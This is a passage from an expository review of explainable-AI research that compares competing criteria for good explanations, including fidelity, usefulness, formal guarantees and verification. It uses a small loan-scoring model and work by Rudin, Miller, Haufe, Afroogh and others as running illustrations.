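The last row is striking because experts and lay investors both rated these two criteria close to fidelity. A refusal notice could meet the stated requirements without showing that the model's prediction was uncertain, or that the reasons depended on a particular reference applicant.

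Researchers and campaigners read further criteria into the AI Act. In *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, Krutský, Němeček and colleagues (2025) regard fidelity as essential for every use. For access to resources such as loans, they add actionability and verifiability, the latter meaning that an expert can compare the explanation with what is already known. They derive their list from legal and technical reasoning, not from tests with applicants. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.

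Existing explanation methods may not satisfy lawyers. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of an automated loan decision, including SHAP values and similar cases with a different outcome. They collected nine questionnaires and interviewed six experts. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking information, and the researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts' views on compliance depended closely on whether an explanation would help applicants exercise their rights, such as contesting the decision.

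## Competing views of what makes a good explanation

Knowing what an explanation is for narrows the choice of criteria, but researchers still disagree about what makes an explanation good in general. Six overlapping views have shaped the debate, and some researchers have written papers supporting more than one.

### Models that explain themselves

Rudin (2018) puts fidelity first in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should stop explaining black boxes and use models that people can read.

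Rudin notes that an explanation of a black box usually means a second model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, so an explanation of a model that people still need must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users cannot tell which cases those are.

A model built to explain another can closely match its outputs and still use different features. COMPAS is a secret scoring system that American courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

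Readable models are an alternative to black boxes only if they are accurate enough. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and explain it. One team won a prize with a readable model instead, and Rudin reports that such models performed as well as the black boxes.

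Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect this, based on the Rashomon effect described earlier: a large, varied set of about equally accurate models probably includes a readable one. For some high-stakes decisions, Rudin suggests banning black boxes wherever a readable model performs as well.

The claim that explanations must be wrong holds only for explanations meant to replace the whole model. The statement "With low utilisation, your score would have been 5.5" is not meant to replace the loan model, and it is exactly true of that model, although incomplete.

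A more practical objection is that a readable model may not exist for the task. Rudin accepted this possibility in 2018 but had not met such a case in years of work on healthcare, criminal justice and finance. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, note that nobody knows how to build a large language model that is readable by design. In *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations* (2025), Swamy, Frej and Käser want researchers to design interpretable neural networks, because methods that explain a finished network often contradict one another.

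People can also misunderstand a model that they can read. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, show this with a small mathematical example, which carries over to loans. Suppose the lender counts inquiries instead of recording only whether there were any. Some inquiries come from an urgent search for credit, which predicts default. The rest come from comparing mortgages, which has nothing to do with default. The file shows the total and the number of mortgage inquiries, so the best model subtracts one from the other:

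points = 2.5 × (all inquiries − mortgage inquiries)

An applicant with three inquiries, two of them for mortgages, gets 2.5 points. People who compare mortgages are not safer borrowers, though a credit officer might conclude from the minus sign that they are. One more mortgage inquiry would raise both counts and leave the score unchanged. The mortgage count is a suppressor variable, a feature that does not predict the outcome by itself but helps the model remove irrelevant variation from another feature. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease affects blood pressure and is unrelated to age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, an accurate model may still need the patient's age. The weights alone do not show which features are suppressors, however simple the model is.

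### Answers to the questions people ask

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) starts with the people who receive an explanation. Miller criticizes researchers for relying on their own intuitions about good explanations, even though the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what other people need. Miller draws four findings from decades of research by philosophers and psychologists on how people explain everyday events to one another.

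People ask why one thing happened instead of another. Miller imagines a program that classifies pictures of small animals. If someone asks why it labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle", the answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. If they ask why it chose "fly" instead of "beetle", the answer is the number of eyes, because both have six legs. The reasons given for a loan decision likewise depend on the reference applicant. Miller's account suggests using the comparison the person has in mind.

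People also expect an explanation to select only some of the causes. The space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded without oxygen, but "faulty seals" is a better explanation because oxygen is present at every launch and faulty seals are rare. People prefer causes to statistics, so a student who asks why they got 50% learns little from hearing that most of the class got about the same. They also expect the explainer to take account of what they already know. By these standards, the full loan formula is a poor explanation for most applicants, even though it is exact.

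The causes people prefer may not be the right ones. In experiments by Lombrozo that Miller describes, participants chose between explaining a patient's symptoms by one disease or by several. They tended to choose the single disease even when they had information showing that the combination was more likely, unless it was much more likely. A lender that followed this preference might blame a refusal on the late payment alone, because the joint effect of a short history and high utilisation is harder to grasp.

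Miller holds that even a popular explanation must be true to be good, but defines truth loosely, to include facts that the listener merely considers likely. An applicant might consider it likely that their age counted against them even though the model never used it. Miller's view is more convincing as a way to choose among faithful explanations than as a substitute for fidelity.

### Better decisions as the test

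A third group judges explanations by what people can do with them. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanations are valuable only if their users can understand and act on them. Even an accurate attribution is useless to the bank if credit officers ignore it.

They also have an argument about scientific progress. Deep learning advanced for years without much theory, because researchers could see from predictive performance whether a new method worked. Research on explanations has no comparable signal. Success at a real task could provide one, but researchers rarely measure it. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explanation from three leading conferences. It found that 56% claimed to test faithfulness and only 11% included user studies. (In a check of 25 of its answers, the researchers agreed with 88%.)

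However, an explanation can improve people's performance without improving their understanding. Suppose credit officers working alone make the right decision in 80% of cases, and the model does so in 90%. Even a meaningless explanation will raise the officers' accuracy to 90% if it persuades them to accept every recommendation. But they will then catch none of the model's errors, and if a recession reduces the model's accuracy to 70%, theirs will fall to 70% too. Haufe and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

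A researcher can expose this problem by scoring people separately on the cases the model got wrong. But the result holds only for that task, those people and that model's mistakes. In the earlier experiment, weights helped people with wine and rules helped them with mushrooms, so little of what is learned from one task may apply to another.

Moshkovitz and colleagues judge explanations by fidelity as well as usefulness. They consider fidelity necessary in most cases but never enough, since a correct explanation may be too coarse to help anyone.

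### Stating the problem first

Haufe and colleagues argue that all these debates start too late, because researchers typically invent an algorithm and then look for uses for it. LIME, for example, came without a definition of which features it should highlight. Without such a definition, the algorithm's output is the only standard of importance, so nobody can show that it is wrong. The classification by Moshkovitz and colleagues supports this complaint, since 77% of the papers proposed a new method and only 11% formally defined any goal for explanations.

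Haufe and colleagues offer one formal requirement as a model, the statistical association property:

the method rates feature j as important ⇒ feature j is associated with the real outcome

Using an applicant with no inquiries as the baseline, B-Shap gives the total inquiry count 7.5 points and the mortgage count −5, although the mortgage count has no association with default. Haufe and colleagues report that LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals can all fail in this way. Fidelity metrics do not reveal the problem. Deleting the mortgage count raises the score from 2.5 to 7.5, so a removal test also rates it as important.

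They propose a process of six steps:

1. Find out what the users need to know.
2. Turn that need into a formal problem.
3. Design a method to solve it.
4. Analyse the method mathematically.
5. Test it on data for which the right answer is known.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

Different users have different problems. A regulator may ask whether sex unduly affects hiring decisions, while a developer may only want to know which features the model doesn't need. Researchers can also show formally that a request is impossible to meet. Karimi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest real-world change that would reverse a decision generally requires complete knowledge of how the features cause one another, which lenders rarely have.

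However, the association property does not cover features that matter only in combination. In Robnik-Šikonja's earlier example, the class depends on whether an odd or even number of three features are "yes". If each feature is like a fair coin toss, none of them alone is associated with the class, although together they determine it. A method that followed the property as written would have to rate all three as unimportant. Yet Haufe and colleagues say that one purpose of explanations should be to discover complex interactions, such as those between genes.

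The property is also the wrong criterion for a refusal notice. If a credit bureau failed to record the two mortgage inquiries, the applicant would score 7.5 instead of 2.5. That applicant needs to know how the model uses the count, whether or not the count predicts default. Haufe and colleagues accept that what counts as correct depends on the use. They also concede that no proof can show that a formal problem captures what people wanted, and they recommend seeking agreement among experts from several fields.

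Another school wants different formal guarantees. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) favours explanations with precise definitions and algorithms that provably satisfy them, and counts even readable models among the approaches that lack rigour. For the loan model, such a guarantee might be that a short history, high utilisation and a delinquency ensure refusal whatever the value of the inquiries entry. This guarantee concerns the model, whereas the association property concerns the data. Researchers who agree that formalisation should come first can therefore still disagree about what to formalise.

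### Replacing explanation with verification

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), including Haufe, doubt that reform is enough. They criticize explanations produced for a finished black box to help users decide how far to trust it. They do not object to readable models or to tools that help developers find faults.

They describe two paradoxes. In the first, an accurate account of a complex network overwhelms most users, while an account simple enough for them is incomplete or false. In the second, if a surrogate model matches the original completely, the original was already readable and needed no surrogate. If the match is incomplete, users need a third model to explain how the first two relate. The same problem applies to the third model, so the series either ends in a complete match or never ends.

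The critics also accuse the field of confusing explanations of a model with explanations of the world. An explanation shows how a model processed a patient's data, but doctors may take it as an account of the disease. The critics also cite evidence that explanations fail to protect users. In one study, people trusted meaningless placebo explanations about as much as real ones. In another, with 457 clinicians, a biased AI system that gave explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias.

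Their main alternative is for qualified experts to test and certify what AI systems produce. Patients have safely taken paracetamol for decades although scientists do not fully understand how it works, because clinical trials have shown that it does. Afroogh and colleagues add three other lines of research:

- a theory of when AI output counts as knowledge;
- systems designed for particular groups of users, with professionals as intermediaries;
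- the study of models' internals for developers, without claims about the outside world.

The paradoxes are weaker than they look. The first is the trade-off between fidelity and compactness, which is severe for some models and mild for others. The translucent refusal letter was both faithful and readable, though the loan model is tiny. The second does not follow, because an imperfect surrogate needs no third model to explain it. The delinquency rule disagrees with the loan model on five of the 16 combinations of entries, and a lender could list those five. A perfect match does not make a surrogate pointless either, because two short rules that reproduced every decision of an unreadable network would make those decisions understandable.

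Verification can be incomplete because some outcomes are never observed. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, whereas a clinical trial follows both the patients who take a drug and those who do not. An accurate reason can help a refused applicant find a mistake in their file, which a certificate cannot do. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge other risks, including bottlenecks, biased experts and capture by powerful interests.

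### Lessons from the philosophy of science

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) is about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network computes its outputs from its internal parts. It begins with two teams that studied the same task and proposed contradictory mechanisms that both seemed valid. Scientists face similar choices between theories, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw criteria from the philosophy of science.

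An explanation must first meet four conditions. It must concern the model itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace a chain of causes step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false. Researchers can then compare valid explanations by their explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider three the most important:

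- simplicity, which they measure by the number of things the explanation assumes, the length of its description or the length of the shortest program that produces it;
- fruitfulness, which is how well it predicts data that were not available when the researcher devised it;
- being hard to vary, which means that no small edit would improve the balance between fit and complexity.

The last has a formula, in which accuracy is the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true:

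score = log(accuracy) − complexity

Rules for the loan decisions can illustrate the arithmetic, although they don't describe a mechanism and so would fail the four conditions. Suppose each rule predicts every past decision with 99% confidence. Complexity is the natural logarithm of the number of options, so naming one of the four entries adds 1.39 and naming one of the 100 past applicants adds 4.61.

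| Refuse if the file shows | Past decisions matched | Log(accuracy) | Complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short history, high utilisation | 99 | −5.60 | 2.77 | −8.37 |
| The same, with an exception for one named applicant | 100 | −1.01 | 7.38 | −8.38 |
| Short history, high utilisation, and either delinquency or inquiries | 100 | −1.01 | 5.55 | −6.55 |
| Short history, delinquency | 100 | −1.01 | 2.77 | −3.78 |

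Under the formula, adding the arbitrary exception slightly worsens the score, while adding the real missing condition improves it. But the last rule gets the best score, even though it is wrong for three of the 16 possible combinations. Favouring simplicity can therefore lead to a false explanation when the data are too uniform. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the virtues indicate truth but don't prove it, and that researchers have not yet agreed on the right measure of simplicity.

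On one view, practical usefulness is a kind of fruitfulness, so if an explanation of a network helps a researcher fix a fault in it, that success is evidence that the explanation is true.

The approach assumes that a true explanation exists. A companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), argues that a network's internal computation is an implicit explanation of its behaviour. On this view, a researcher's account is faithful if its steps, and not only its outputs, match the network's. The paper acknowledges that the project depends on the conjecture that people can understand the methods networks learn.

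### Where the views part

| View | What the explanation is about | Can researchers rank criteria without knowing the use? | Role of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin | The model | Partly, since fidelity always matters but readability depends on the field | Required |
| Miller | An event, in terms that suit the listener | No | Required, but loosely defined |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | The model, for a particular user | No | Required in most cases |
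| Haufe and colleagues | Whatever the formal problem specifies, often the model and its data | No, but for a given use correctness comes before robustness | Required |
| Afroogh and colleagues | For users, the world; for developers, the model | No, since users and developers need different things | Required |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | The model's internal mechanism | Largely | The aim, for which the virtues are evidence |

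Whether the −5 points for mortgage inquiries are a good explanation depends heavily on what they are meant to explain. The figure is correct about the model but misleading as a statement about default, and its effect on an applicant's understanding depends on what the applicant infers from it. It would meet Rudin's standard but fail the association property.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closest to a ranking that holds for every use, because evidence that an explanation is true does not depend on who wants the explanation. But they leave part of the ranking open when accuracy and simplicity conflict. In those cases they look for explanations that cannot improve on one without losing some of the other, and there may be many of these.

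The disagreement about truth among the six papers is limited to how much an explanation may simplify or leave out, and whether truth is enough to make it good. None of the papers defends an explanation that its author knows to be false.

### Disputes about words

Some of these disagreements would disappear if everyone used the same definitions. Explanations must be wrong if "explanation" means an imitation of the whole model, but some can be right if the term also covers true statements about single cases. Rudin and Haufe and colleagues are both right about the mortgage formula because they mean different things by "interpret". Rudin calls a weighted sum interpretable because people can follow the calculation. Haufe and colleagues deny that anyone can interpret it from its weights alone, because the weights do not show what role each feature plays in the data.

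The name of the field is a less clear case. Rudin would call most surrogates "summaries of predictions", and Afroogh and colleagues would let developers keep LIME and SHAP as model analysis. Neither change would alter what the tools compute, but Afroogh and colleagues insist that the word matters because "explanation" leads users to expect insight into the world. Researchers could test that by showing people the same attribution under different names.

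Other disputes are about facts, so shared definitions would make them easier to study but wouldn't settle them. Nobody yet knows whether readable models can match large language models, whether people can understand most of what networks learn, or whether expert certification would prevent more harm than explanations do.

The hardest dispute is about values. Suppose a bank finds that its officers make slightly better decisions with a vague but reassuring explanation than with an exact one. People who put usefulness first would have the bank give officers the vague explanation, but people who put fidelity first would object that officers who passed it on to refused applicants would be giving them a poor account of why they were refused. The two sides could agree on every definition and measurement and still disagree about what the bank owes those applicants.
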